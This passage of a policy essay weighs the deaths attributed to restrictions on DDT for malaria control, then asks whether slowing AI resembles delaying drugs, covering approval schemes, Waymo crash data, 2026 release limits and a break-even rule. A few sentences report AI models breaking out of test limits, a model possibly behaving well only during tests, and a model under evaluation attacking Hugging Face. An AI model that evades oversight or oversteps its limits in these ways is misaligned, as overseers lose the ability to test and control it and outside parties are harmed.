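Bate answered Quiggin and Lambert in Prospect's *DDT works* (2008). He agreed that governments were right to phase out DDT on farms, and said Carson was not to blame for what her followers did after her death. The New Republic's *Debating DDT* notes that he also conceded that there had never been a worldwide ban on DDT for malaria control. Quiggin began his response, *In praise of Rachel Carson* (2008), with the points on which he and Bate agreed.

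Much of the remaining dispute was about motives. Quiggin and Lambert portrayed Bate as a tobacco lobbyist who wanted to divide environmentalists from public health experts. Bate said he had done about a month's consulting for Philip Morris in 1998 and had asked the company to fund a campaign for DDT, but never got a reply. Oreskes and Conway see a broader motive, to make people more suspicious of regulation in general by convincing them that one of its famous successes was a mistake. That may explain why the claim became popular, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Opponents of DDT had interests too. Bayer, which sells more expensive insecticides, regarded DDT as a commercial threat, according to an email that the *Financial Times* obtained.

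Bate corrects one factual error by his critics Quiggin and Lambert, who wrote that American officials had never used the 1972 exception for public health emergencies. Officials had used it against fleas carrying plague in Colorado, New Mexico and Nevada.

Bate's main argument no longer depends on a ban. He argues that the campaign against DDT made aid agencies and WHO officials unwilling to support its use even where it was legal. Allan Schapira, a WHO malaria expert, confirmed part of this. Quiggin and Lambert quote him as saying that donors sometimes insisted on another insecticide when a government wanted DDT and had evidence that it was the best choice. Critics also point to South Africa, which had a malaria epidemic after it stopped spraying DDT in 1996.

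Bate says the number of deaths is impossible to know but "must be millions", counting malaria, yellow fever, dengue and other insect-borne diseases. He gives no calculation, but a rough one is possible for malaria. Around 2000, malaria killed about 1.5 of every 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa each year. If spraying halved that rate, keeping DDT from 10 million people would cause 7,500 deaths a year. For malaria deaths alone to reach 2 million in 30 years, pressure from donors and campaigners would have had to keep DDT from about 90 million Africans throughout, with no other insecticide or bed nets to replace it. Those people would also have had to live where mosquitoes were still vulnerable to DDT, under governments that could have afforded to spray their houses twice a year.

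## Did pressure against DDT do harm anywhere?

The best evidence that giving up DDT led to deaths comes from KwaZulu-Natal, a South African province bordering Mozambique. Health workers there had sprayed houses with DDT since 1946, and by the mid-1970s they had wiped out *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that feeds mainly on people and spreads malaria all year round. In 1996 the province switched to deltamethrin, a pyrethroid insecticide.

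In late 1999 scientists found *Anopheles funestus* again, inside houses that workers had sprayed with deltamethrin, a pyrethroid. Hargreaves, Koekemoer and colleagues (2000) report in *Anopheles funestus resistant to pyrethroid insecticides in South Africa* that recorded malaria at Ndumu, near the border, had risen more than sixfold since 1995. Many of the mosquitoes survived a pyrethroid in tests, but DDT killed them all, according to Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues (2012) in *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*. The province went back to DDT in March 2000.

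| Period | Recorded cases in KwaZulu-Natal | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 season | about 600 | Yearly spraying with DDT |
| 1999–2000 season | more than 30,000 | Resistant mosquitoes found; DDT returns |
| 2001 | 9,473 | Clinics start using a new malaria drug |
| 2010 | 380 | DDT still in use |

The figures for the two seasons come from Duffy and Mutabingwa's *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa* (2005), and the later ones come from Moonasar and colleagues. The rise looks steeper than it should because a severe drought in 1991–92 left mosquitoes few places to breed.

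Published counts of malaria deaths in the province in 2000 differ. Moonasar and colleagues report 340, while *The feasibility of malaria elimination in South Africa* (Maharaj, Morris and colleagues, 2012) reports 122. Moonasar's figures for the three malaria districts add up to only 120, so the lower total may leave out people who died elsewhere in the province.

### DDT or the new drug?

Malaria was also becoming harder to treat. By 2000 the standard drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, cured only 11 percent of patients in a trial at Ndumu. In January 2001 the province replaced it with artemether-lumefantrine, which cured 99 percent. Patients were also less infectious after taking the new drug, with 2 percent carrying the form of the parasite that mosquitoes pick up, compared with 57 percent after the old one.

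Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005) report these trial results in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*. They also reviewed records from three hospitals and a clinic in the worst-affected district, where malaria deaths fell by 89 percent between 2000 and 2001. They concluded that nobody could accurately separate the effects of the drug and the spraying, because the province had deliberately introduced them close together.

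Duffy and Mutabingwa point out that cases began to fall after the DDT spraying and before the new drug was introduced. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because malaria in the province peaks between January and May and would have fallen after March anyway. The start of the next season is a better test. Cases dropped in December 2000, when they usually rise, despite heavy rain in November and before the new drug had arrived. But spraying had also begun across the border in southern Mozambique that October, so DDT may not explain all of the December drop either.

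Two comparisons support DDT. Swaziland, which lies between the two South African provinces that had stopped using DDT, kept spraying it. *Malaria trends in South Africa and Swaziland* (Govere, Durrheim and Kunene, 2002) found no similar rise in cases there, although Swaziland also used a different malaria drug. Within KwaZulu-Natal, the response to DDT was slowest in Mamfene, where 58 percent of the buildings were modern and still sprayed with pyrethroid. Workers used DDT only on mud, reed and wooden houses because it leaves ugly marks on paint and plaster.

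Barnes and colleagues also cite an area of north-western Thailand where a similar drug combination cut malaria by 47 percent in a year with no change in mosquito control. If the new drug had done the same in KwaZulu-Natal, cases there would have fallen from 41,786 in 2000 to about 22,000 in 2001. The actual figure was 9,473, so spraying on both sides of the border would have had to cut those 22,000 cases by more than half. By this rough estimate, the drug and the spraying contributed similarly to the decline.

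### What the switch cost

The switch to pyrethroids did not cause the whole epidemic. In the Department of Health's *MALARIA* (1996), South African officials blamed heavy rain for a sharp increase in malaria early that year. The increase also affected the Northern Province, which Moonasar and colleagues do not list among the two provinces that gave up DDT. A few weeks later, the department had counted more than 16,000 cases and at least 108 deaths nationwide. The old malaria drug began failing around the same time.

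South Africa recorded about 1,300 malaria deaths from 1996 to 2000, including 453 in 2000, the worst year. About 50 deaths a year were normal before the epidemic, so roughly 1,000 more people died than in ordinary years. The rain and the failing drug caused some of these extra deaths, and the switch to pyrethroids probably caused several hundred.

South Africans made this decision themselves. Officials were under pressure from environmentalists, but many residents also disliked the marks DDT left on their walls, and deltamethrin seemed to work as well at the same price. Moonasar and colleagues mention only the residents' attitudes. The government corrected its mistake quickly, bringing DDT back about five months after scientists identified the mosquito. Neighbouring Mpumalanga followed in November 2000 despite environmentalists' objections (Samayende 2000, *Mpumalanga uses DDT to swat malaria*).

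DDT was not the only possible remedy either. Maharaj and colleagues cite tests in which the resistant mosquitoes were still vulnerable to carbamates, another family of insecticides, and the teams in southern Mozambique used a carbamate. It costs more than DDT and wears off sooner, so workers must spray more often. The mistake in 1996 was to rely on a single new insecticide without checking often enough that it still killed the mosquitoes.

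### Donors and trading partners

South Africa paid for its own spraying, so its epidemic is weak evidence on whether rich countries forced poor ones to give up DDT. Mozambique is a better test. In March 2000 the *BMJ* reported that, according to a Mozambican health official, the country had stopped using DDT decades earlier because donors, who provided 80 percent of the health budget, would not allow it. Roger Bate has written that Belize and Bolivia admitted giving it up under pressure from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). These accounts are more believable because Schapira, who worked for WHO and had no reason to exaggerate, also said that donors sometimes insisted on another insecticide.

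USAID denied that politics was the reason. Anne Peterson, who ran its global health work in the early 2000s, said the methods it paid for, mainly bed nets and drugs, were as effective as DDT. She may have been right about places with no spraying teams.

European buyers were another source of pressure. In 2005 Ugandan newspapers reported that an EU diplomat had warned the government that spraying DDT could endanger the country's food exports. European officials said the EU would not punish house spraying itself but would reject food with too much DDT in it. Exporters had some reason to worry, because DDT meant for houses can end up on farms. The leaked Bayer email went much further, backing an EU ban on farm imports from any country that used DDT, according to The Nation.

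Uganda sprayed DDT in two northern districts in 2008, until companies that exported organic crops went to court and stopped it. The government later sprayed northern Uganda with a carbamate, and malaria fell sharply, but it came back after the spraying ended in 2014. Losing DDT therefore mattered mainly because it left a gap before the carbamate arrived, and because a cheaper insecticide might have allowed the spraying to last longer.

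There seems to be no full list of the countries that donors or buyers discouraged from using DDT, and critics usually name a handful. *Long-lasting control of Anopheles arabiensis by a single spray application* reports that few African countries outside the south had a large spraying programme to lose. Pressure also failed in many places. In 2006, 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa were spraying houses and ten of them used DDT, according to SouthAfrica.info's *WHO follows SA's lead on DDT*. But these numbers leave out governments that might have started spraying if donors had offered to pay for DDT.

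The number of deaths depends almost entirely on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that donors kept 3 million Mozambicans out of a spraying programme for ten years, and that spraying would have halved a malaria death rate of 1.5 per 1,000 people a year:

3,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.5 × 10 = 22,500 deaths

The true number could be close to zero if the civil war, which lasted until 1992, would have kept spraying teams out, or if Mozambique lacked the staff. Donors could also have paid for another insecticide, in which case the refusal to spray at all caused the harm. A toll in the tens of thousands across all the affected countries is plausible, but nobody has the records to confirm it.

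### The campaign to keep DDT legal

Amir Attaran, a lawyer and biologist, led the best-known effort to prevent a ban on DDT during the Stockholm Convention talks. He worked with the Malaria Foundation International, which got more than 400 doctors and scientists to sign an open letter against a ban. In December 2000 he and Rajendra Maharaj, a South African malaria official, argued in the *BMJ* that a ban would put poor people's lives at risk for a small environmental benefit. Negotiators finished the treaty in Johannesburg that same month. South Africa had resumed using DDT earlier that year.

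According to The Nation, the environmental groups that had wanted a total ban quickly changed their minds once they learned that some countries still used DDT against malaria. Attaran said they could be accused only of "naïveté". That is generous to organisations that had campaigned about the chemical for decades, but Attaran was one of their main opponents.

The campaign probably saved lives. Under a 2007 deadline, the ten African countries using DDT would have had to buy carbamates or other chemicals at several times the price, and some would have sprayed fewer houses. A deadline could also have encouraged donors to pay the difference, but the exemption meant that malaria programmes did not have to depend on donors doing so.

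### Malaria and spraying in Latin America

Donald Roberts and colleagues made the broadest statistical case in *DDT, Global Strategies, and a Malaria Control Crisis in South America* (1997), which covered 21 countries in the Americas. Countries that test more people find more cases, so the researchers adjusted each year's malaria rate to the level of testing in 1965. The adjusted rates stayed low until the late 1970s and then climbed steeply. In two regression models, malaria was higher where and when workers sprayed fewer houses. Ecuador, which had increased its use of DDT since 1993, was the only country with a large fall in malaria, of 61 percent.

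The cut in spraying very probably contributed to the rise in malaria, but the correlation cannot show how much, because any two trends that run in opposite directions over twenty years will be correlated. Over the same years, settlers and gold miners moved into the Amazon, where they slept in open shelters with few walls to spray. The parasite also became resistant to chloroquine, the cheapest drug, and governments in debt cut their health budgets.

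The study also measured spraying, so it cannot show that countries needed DDT in particular. Brazil gave up DDT for malaria control in the 1990s and later cut its cases from about 600,000 in 2005 to fewer than 150,000 in 2014 with other insecticides, nets and faster treatment. Mexico stopped using DDT by 2000 under an agreement with the United States and Canada, and its cases kept falling.

*Smacking Down Malaria Misconceptions* (Goklany 2010), a post on a blog known for attacking climate science, uses Roberts's work and adds other examples. In the Peruvian region of Loreto, which stopped using DDT in 1988, cases of the deadly falciparum malaria rose from none that year to more than 54,000 in 1997. The region recorded 85 deaths in 1997, about one for every 640 cases. Malaria in the Americas made many people ill but killed relatively few, so even a large rise there could not account for millions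 of deaths.

Goklany also says that an epidemic in Madagascar in the mid-1980s killed 100,000 people after the country suspended DDT, and that cases fell by 90 percent after two annual rounds of spraying. Other estimates put the deaths in the tens of thousands. Like Sri Lanka, Madagascar had stopped spraying because malaria had nearly vanished, in its case from the highlands, and a shortage of chloroquine made the epidemic worse. Goklany's numbers need checking because he reports 2.5 million cases in Sri Lanka by 1969, nearly five times the official count.

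### What DDT does to people

A fair count of the deaths from giving up DDT would subtract any harm the spraying would have done. DDT rarely poisons anyone quickly. The concern is the small amounts that stay in body fat for years. People who live in sprayed houses often have far more DDT in their blood than other people.

Breast cancer is the most studied risk of DDT. In 2001 Francine Laden and colleagues pooled five American studies, with about 1,400 patients, and found no link between breast cancer and the level of DDT's main breakdown product in women's blood. Most of the blood samples came from middle-aged women, years after their exposure. Barbara Cohn and colleagues instead used samples that Californian women had given around the time they had children, between 1959 and 1967. In 2007 they reported that, among women who had been under 14 when DDT came into wide use, those with high levels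 were five times as likely to develop breast cancer before 50. In 2015 they reported that daughters whose mothers had high levels during pregnancy had nearly four times the risk.

Cohn's results suggest that exposure matters most while the breasts are developing, which would explain why the pooled studies missed the effect. But each of her studies included only about 100 to 130 women with cancer, so the size of the risk is very uncertain. The WHO's cancer agency classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, citing limited evidence that it causes cancers of the liver, testicles and lymph system.

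The findings on children are mixed. In 2006, Brenda Eskenazi and colleagues reported that among Mexican-American farm workers' families in California, toddlers whose mothers had ten times as much DDT in their blood scored 2 to 3 points lower on a test of mental development. In 2018, her team found no such link among about 750 children in Limpopo, a South African province where workers still spray houses. However, children whose mothers had more pyrethroid in their bodies had somewhat lower scores for social and emotional development. If pyrethroids caused the lower scores, replacing DDT with them swaps one possible harm for another. *Integrating environmental health and genomics research in Africa*, which describes the Limpopo project, notes that researchers have not fully evaluated the side effects of house spraying.

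The most serious possibility is that DDT kills infants. In the 1960s, American women with more DDT in their blood were more likely to give birth early, and some studies found that they breastfed for a shorter time. In 2003 Aimin Chen and Walter Rogan estimated that if DDT had the same effects in Africa, spraying could cause about as many infant deaths as it prevents. Their estimate applies American data to African mothers, and no one has observed a rise in infant deaths from DDT in a sprayed population. It also leaves out the older children and adults whom spraying protects. Where malaria is usually rare, as in KwaZulu-Natal, the possible harm to infants could still cancel much of the benefit of spraying except during an epidemic.

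### What has replaced DDT

In September 2006 Arata Kochi, the new head of WHO's malaria programme, announced that the organisation would promote house spraying again, including with DDT. Quiggin and Lambert write in Prospect that the announcement did little more than restate existing policy, but that it pleased the critics and brought in money, especially from the US government. USAID began paying for DDT in some African countries. In 2007 WHO concluded that long-lasting insecticidal nets were more cost-effective than DDT spraying where malaria was intense. WHO still accepts DDT for house spraying where local mosquitoes are vulnerable to it.

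Nets have since prevented far more malaria than spraying. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, and credited nets with 68 percent, better drugs with 22 percent and house spraying with 10 percent. This is partly because donors paid for hundreds of millions of nets and for spraying far fewer houses. The number of people protected by spraying worldwide also fell, from about 150 million in 2010 to well under 100 million in the early 2020s, partly because the insecticides that still work are expensive.

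Henk van den Berg and colleagues found that the world used roughly 3,800 tonnes of DDT against disease in 2014, about 30 percent less than in 2001. India, the largest user, set a target of stopping by 2020 and later changed it to 2024, but it is still on the Stockholm Convention's DDT register.

Resistance limits how much DDT could do now. DDT and pyrethroids attack the same channel in an insect's nerves, and a mutation in that channel, common among West African mosquitoes, protects against both. The mosquitoes that invaded KwaZulu-Natal had a different defence, enzymes that break down pyrethroids but not DDT, so going back to DDT worked there. A West African government that copied South Africa would probably have benefited much less. Even in KwaZulu-Natal, scientists had found DDT resistance in a second malaria mosquito, *Anopheles arabiensis*, by 2003.

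*Community based integrated vector management for malaria control* reports that Ethiopia stopped using DDT in 2010 because of resistance and pollution and switched to pyrethroids, but resistance to those soon became widespread too. Since 2012 the health ministry has used different families of insecticide in different areas, based on tests of local mosquitoes.

Manufacturers have also introduced a longer-lasting form of pirimiphos-methyl, an older insecticide, that can protect a house for most of a malaria season, and nets that combine a pyrethroid with chlorfenapyr, which kills mosquitoes in a different way. The combination nets cut malaria among Tanzanian children by about 44 percent over two years compared with ordinary nets, and WHO recommended them in 2023. They cost more, and in 2025 the United States, which had paid for much of Africa's malaria control, sharply cut its foreign aid.

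## Is slowing AI like delaying a drug?

Both sides of the debate over restricting AI cite the FDA. Opponents of restrictions say the agency's caution kills patients, and they warn against creating another like it. Supporters say it keeps dangerous products off the market and lets people trust the ones it approves.

### What each side claims

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made an extreme version of the graveyard argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprints his claim that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He listed car crashes and pandemics among the causes of death that AI could fix, and he called it "a form of murder" when people die because AI that would have saved them was suppressed. He blamed the precautionary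 principle for holding back nuclear power. He did not estimate how many people a slowdown would kill, or say which AI systems would have saved them.

A columnist replied in Fortune (2023) by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and pointed to the lives that AI might end. Some politicians now want a general halt. In the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for a pause in AI development. He cited tests in which AI models had broken out of their intended limits, and a Stanford team that had used AI to make new viruses.

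Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs. A Stanford team has used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus, so they might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. But the team used a model trained on genomes, so a pause that covered only the most capable general-purpose models would not have stopped that work.

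Other critics worry less about deaths than about power. The Cato Institute said in a July 2026 post that the FDA can impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and that an equivalent for AI would probably punish companies the government dislikes. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to handle.

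Supporters of approval include Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. Hassett said in May 2026 that new models should reach the public once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Hinton called for an FDA-style system that October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

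*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites clinical trials as a precedent for independent checks on companies. The precedent fits less well than Hatheway suggests, because drug companies run most of their own trials. The FDA provides the independent check by reviewing the trial plans, inspecting the records and reanalysing the data. An AI regulator would need experts who could do the same, and Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs join private companies.

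Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that regulation doesn't have to slow an industry. He cites environmental standards for cars, which he says created Tesla and BYD instead of killing the car industry. Like drugs, cars need premarket approval in the United States, because regulators must certify their emissions before a company can sell them. But car companies know the numerical standard in advance, and nobody has yet written a similar one for AI.

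### A scheme for approving AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains one of the most detailed proposals. It opens with a 1937 disaster in which an American company sold a liquid version of a drug for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by passing the 1938 drug safety law. This is an easy case for premarket approval, because one simple laboratory test would have revealed the danger.

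The scheme follows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft, more closely than it follows the FDA. It would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold no model had passed when the proposal came out. For those models, a new federal agency would control each stage.

1. Before training, the company describes the model, predicts what it will be able to do at several points during training, and shows that thieves could not steal it. Training cannot start without the agency's permission.
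2. During training, the agency compares the model's abilities with the predictions. It can force a pause if, for example, the model already matches the world's best when training is a third complete. Meanwhile the company and the agency settle which requirements the model must meet and which tests will show that it does.
3. After training, the company runs the tests and the agency repeats a sample of them. If the model passes, the company may release it under stated conditions.
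4. After release, the company reports incidents. The agency inspects, and it can suspend or revoke permission.

The FDA also controls testing before a drug goes on sale, but a chemist can make a new compound without asking anyone. Under this scheme, a company would need permission to create the product.

The evidence for the FAA's success is that only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time of the proposal. That count leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the plane and left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Flying is still extremely safe, but pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve part of the credit.

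*Certified Safe* acknowledges several problems with its proposal. A company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. The training threshold could also become a poor measure of ability, since by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters was outperforming a 2021 model with 280 billion. The hardest problem may be writing a complete list of requirements, for which the proposal cites *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines. Supporters of approval often cite that paper too, although its subtitle puts the "pitfalls" of approval before its "plausibility".

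### Where the comparison holds

The historical cases depended heavily on five features of the product. The table compares a typical drug with a driverless car and a frontier model on these features.

| Feature | Drug | Driverless car | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined benefit that someone has measured | Holds | Holds, on the maker's figures | Holds for some uses, fails for the model as a whole |
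| Tests that predict harm | Mostly holds | Partly holds | Disputed |
| A product that the maker can withdraw | Holds | Holds | Holds until somebody else has a copy |
| Harm confined to users | Mostly holds | Fails, but each crash harms few people | Fails for the largest risks |
| A known point of readiness | Holds | Holds city by city | Holds for a finished model only |

Researchers can measure the benefit of one use of AI much as they would measure a drug's. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång's team found that radiologists using AI detected 29 percent more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Detection is a surrogate endpoint, so the trial did not show that more women survived. It did compare a specific tool with an alternative, but nobody can run such a trial for everything a frontier model might do.

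Drug trials predict harm because the patients in them resemble the patients who will take the drug later. AI testers have an advantage over drug companies because they can run thousands of tests in a day. But after approval, users may get round a model's safeguards, and researchers may find new techniques that increase its abilities. A model might also behave well only during tests, a risk that *Certified Safe* mentions. Volkswagen similarly sold about 11 million diesels with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Its engineers did this deliberately, whereas the worry about AI is that a model could learn to do it in training.

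Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in a way its testers had not foreseen. Londoño sees this as a reason to build better test environments, not to stop development. That is sensible advice for future tests, but the attack also means that OpenAI had misjudged what its model could do. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues more broadly that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

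A company can withdraw an AI model more easily than a drug as long as the model stays on the company's servers, because it can switch the model off. But a trained model is in effect a computer file, and once the company publishes the file or a thief copies it, the company can't recall it.

Most of the harm from a drug falls on the person who takes it, though thalidomide and DES also injured children in the womb. A frontier model could harm people who have never used it, such as the customers of a hacked bank. An October opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, bases its case for licensing on this difference. It argues that insurers can pay the victims of an explosion at a chemical plant, but nobody could compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the law has to act beforehand. This argument would hold even if the FDA had killed more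 people than it saved, but it depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and whether licensing would prevent it.

Americans benefited from waiting on thalidomide because its dangers emerged abroad first. A country that holds back a frontier AI model cannot count on the same protection, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease enabled by a model released elsewhere could cross the border before anybody had learned from it.

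The count of deaths from delaying a drug starts when a good trial shows that the drug works. A finished AI model has a similar starting date, because the company knows when training ended and when it would otherwise have released the model. A pause in development stops companies from making models whose abilities nobody knows, so the resulting deaths would be as hard to estimate as deaths from never developing a drug.

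### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the AI systems most like a new drug, because they do one job and people can count the injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

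| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |

Waymo did the measuring itself, using crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency. The reports are public, so other researchers can check them. A peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims. This supports the result with a different kind of data, but it was not independent of Waymo.

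Human crash rates are harder to establish than Waymo's. Americans fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any reported injury. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An error in the weighting would change the results, but it would have to be enormous to explain a gap this wide.

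The results may not apply everywhere, because they come from five areas where it rarely snows, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober, experienced driver probably gains less than the average suggests.

The table does not show how many lives the cars saved. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in crashes that killed about three people over this distance, which is too few to reveal a difference in deaths. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths very likely, but the size of the fall in deaths is uncertain.

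Waymo estimated, when its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, that they were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. A ban on a fleet of that size would therefore cause about 45 more serious crashes a year. It would cause at most two or three more deaths, even if the cars never killed anyone:

4 million miles × 52 weeks × 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 2.5 deaths

The toll could become much larger as the fleet grows. If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and cut deaths by 80 percent, they would save about 3,000 lives a year. A one-year ban today would lead to that many deaths only if it delayed the whole expansion by a year. Waymo's growth also depends on the price of its cars and how quickly it can prepare for new cities, so it might make up some of the lost time.

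Regulators have also removed driverless cars from the road. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver's car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, eventually gave up the taxi business. The suspension did not stop Waymo, which shows that regulators who judge each product separately can remove a bad one without delaying others that are good.

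### What people delayed in 2026

Slowing AI could mean at least three policies, each with a different potential death toll. The narrowest is requiring approval for a single application, as already happens in medicine, where the FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. If the agency took a year too long to authorise a tool that reads medical scans, an analyst could estimate the resulting deaths with the formula used for drug delays.

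Limits on releasing a model affect all of its uses, but only for people who don't yet have access to it. Several such limits affected American companies in the spring and early summer of 2026.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, but worked with selected companies to fix flaws it had found | Open-ended |
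| 2 June | US government | Set up voluntary government access to the most capable models before release | 30 days |
| June | US government | Revoked public access to Fable, another Anthropic model | Open-ended |
| June | OpenAI, at the government's apparent request | Limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies | Open-ended |

The government had considered something closer to drug approval. On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony, saying he disliked parts of it (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June made review optional (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* gives the 30-day period and describes a classified process for measuring models' hacking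 abilities. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) approvingly reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system.

Ball thought the order had created a licensing system anyway. In *What Should Be Done*, a June post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he cited the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. He shared the government's concern about the models, but complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to show before it could release one. If he is right, these limits were worse than FDA review in an important way, because the FDA tells drug companies what kind of evidence it wants and has deadlines for answering them. An open-ended hold with no published standard is more like Bangladesh's treatment of Golden Rice, which officials neither approved nor refused.

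The 32-day wait for Pfizer's Covid vaccine probably caused thousands of deaths, and the 30-day period is almost as long. For an AI model, the number of deaths from a delay depends on how much better the model is than its predecessor. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors using a new model would prevent 1,000 more deaths a year than they do with the old one. A 30-day hold would then cause 1,000 × 30/365, or about 82 deaths, if it delayed their use of the model by the full 30 days. It might cause none if the company gave the government access while still running its own tests.

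Holding back a model with strong hacking skills also hinders defenders, who Londoño argues need the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's work with companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase provided some of this benefit without a general release, but hospitals and small businesses that run their own software may have been left with flaws that nobody fixed.

A pause in development would cause the broadest delay, because it would hold back every later model and all of its uses. It is also the hardest policy to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover an engineer who uses an AI coding tool to improve the training of the next model. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, sees more promise in requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before they use it to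 build its successor. That rule would resemble an FDA decision about one product, and would delay only the models that failed the evaluation.

The number of deaths from a general pause would depend on what the delayed models could have done and on whether developers could catch up afterwards. Researchers would keep having ideas during a pause, and manufacturers might keep making faster chips, so a one-year pause could delay progress by less than a year. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient waiting for surgery applies mainly to this kind of delay, because it concerns an AI that nobody has built yet.

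## How much delay to AI would a lower risk justify?

Nobody can count the deaths that a general pause in AI would cause, but we can still ask how much safer a pause would have to make AI to be worthwhile. Some researchers think that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone, and that more time would help them prevent it. But during a pause, people whom AI might have saved would die.

### A break-even rule

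Start with the assumption that most favours speed, which is that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. Let m be the share of people who die in an ordinary year. Let p be the chance that AI kills everyone if companies build it now, and q the chance if they build it a year later. Without the delay, the average person survives with probability 1 − p. With it, she has to live through the year and then survive the arrival of AI. The delay improves her chances if

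(1 − m)(1 − q) > 1 − p

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so m is 0.76 percent. If p is 10 percent, q has to be below 1 − 0.9 ÷ 0.9924, or about 9.3 percent, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.69 percentage points.

AI is unlikely to end all deaths. Suppose that it prevented 5 percent of them, or 3.1 million a year, which is about two-thirds of the number Sinn credited to vaccines. Each year of delay would then cause a twentieth as many deaths, and the required cut in risk would shrink in proportion:

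p − q > 0.05 × m(1 − p) ÷ (1 − m) = 0.034 of a percentage point

As a check, 0.034 percent of 8.2 billion people is 2.8 million, which matches the 3.1 million lives AI would save in the year multiplied by the 90 percent chance that it does not kill everyone first.

| Risk without delay | Required cut if AI ends all deaths | Required cut if AI prevents 5% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.019 points |
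| 10% | 0.69 points | 0.034 points |
| 2% | 0.75 points | 0.037 points |
| 0.5% | No cut is enough | 0.038 points |

In the bottom row, the average person is less likely to die from AI than from other causes in an ordinary year. If AI really would end all deaths, waiting a year would therefore be a mistake even if it removed the risk completely. Longer delays need larger cuts in risk. At a constant death rate, a ten-year delay would have to lower a 10 percent risk to 2.9 percent, and no delay longer than about 14 years could be worthwhile at that level of risk.

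The numbers of deaths and people are well known, and small errors in them hardly matter. The share of deaths that AI would prevent matters a great deal, but it is a guess, as are p and q. Informed people put the risk anywhere from under 1 percent to over 95 percent, so nobody could observe whether a year's work had lowered it by 0.7 percentage points, let alone 0.03. The rule shows roughly how large a reduction in risk a supporter of delay has to believe in. If AI's benefits resemble those of a very good set of new medicines, that reduction is very small.

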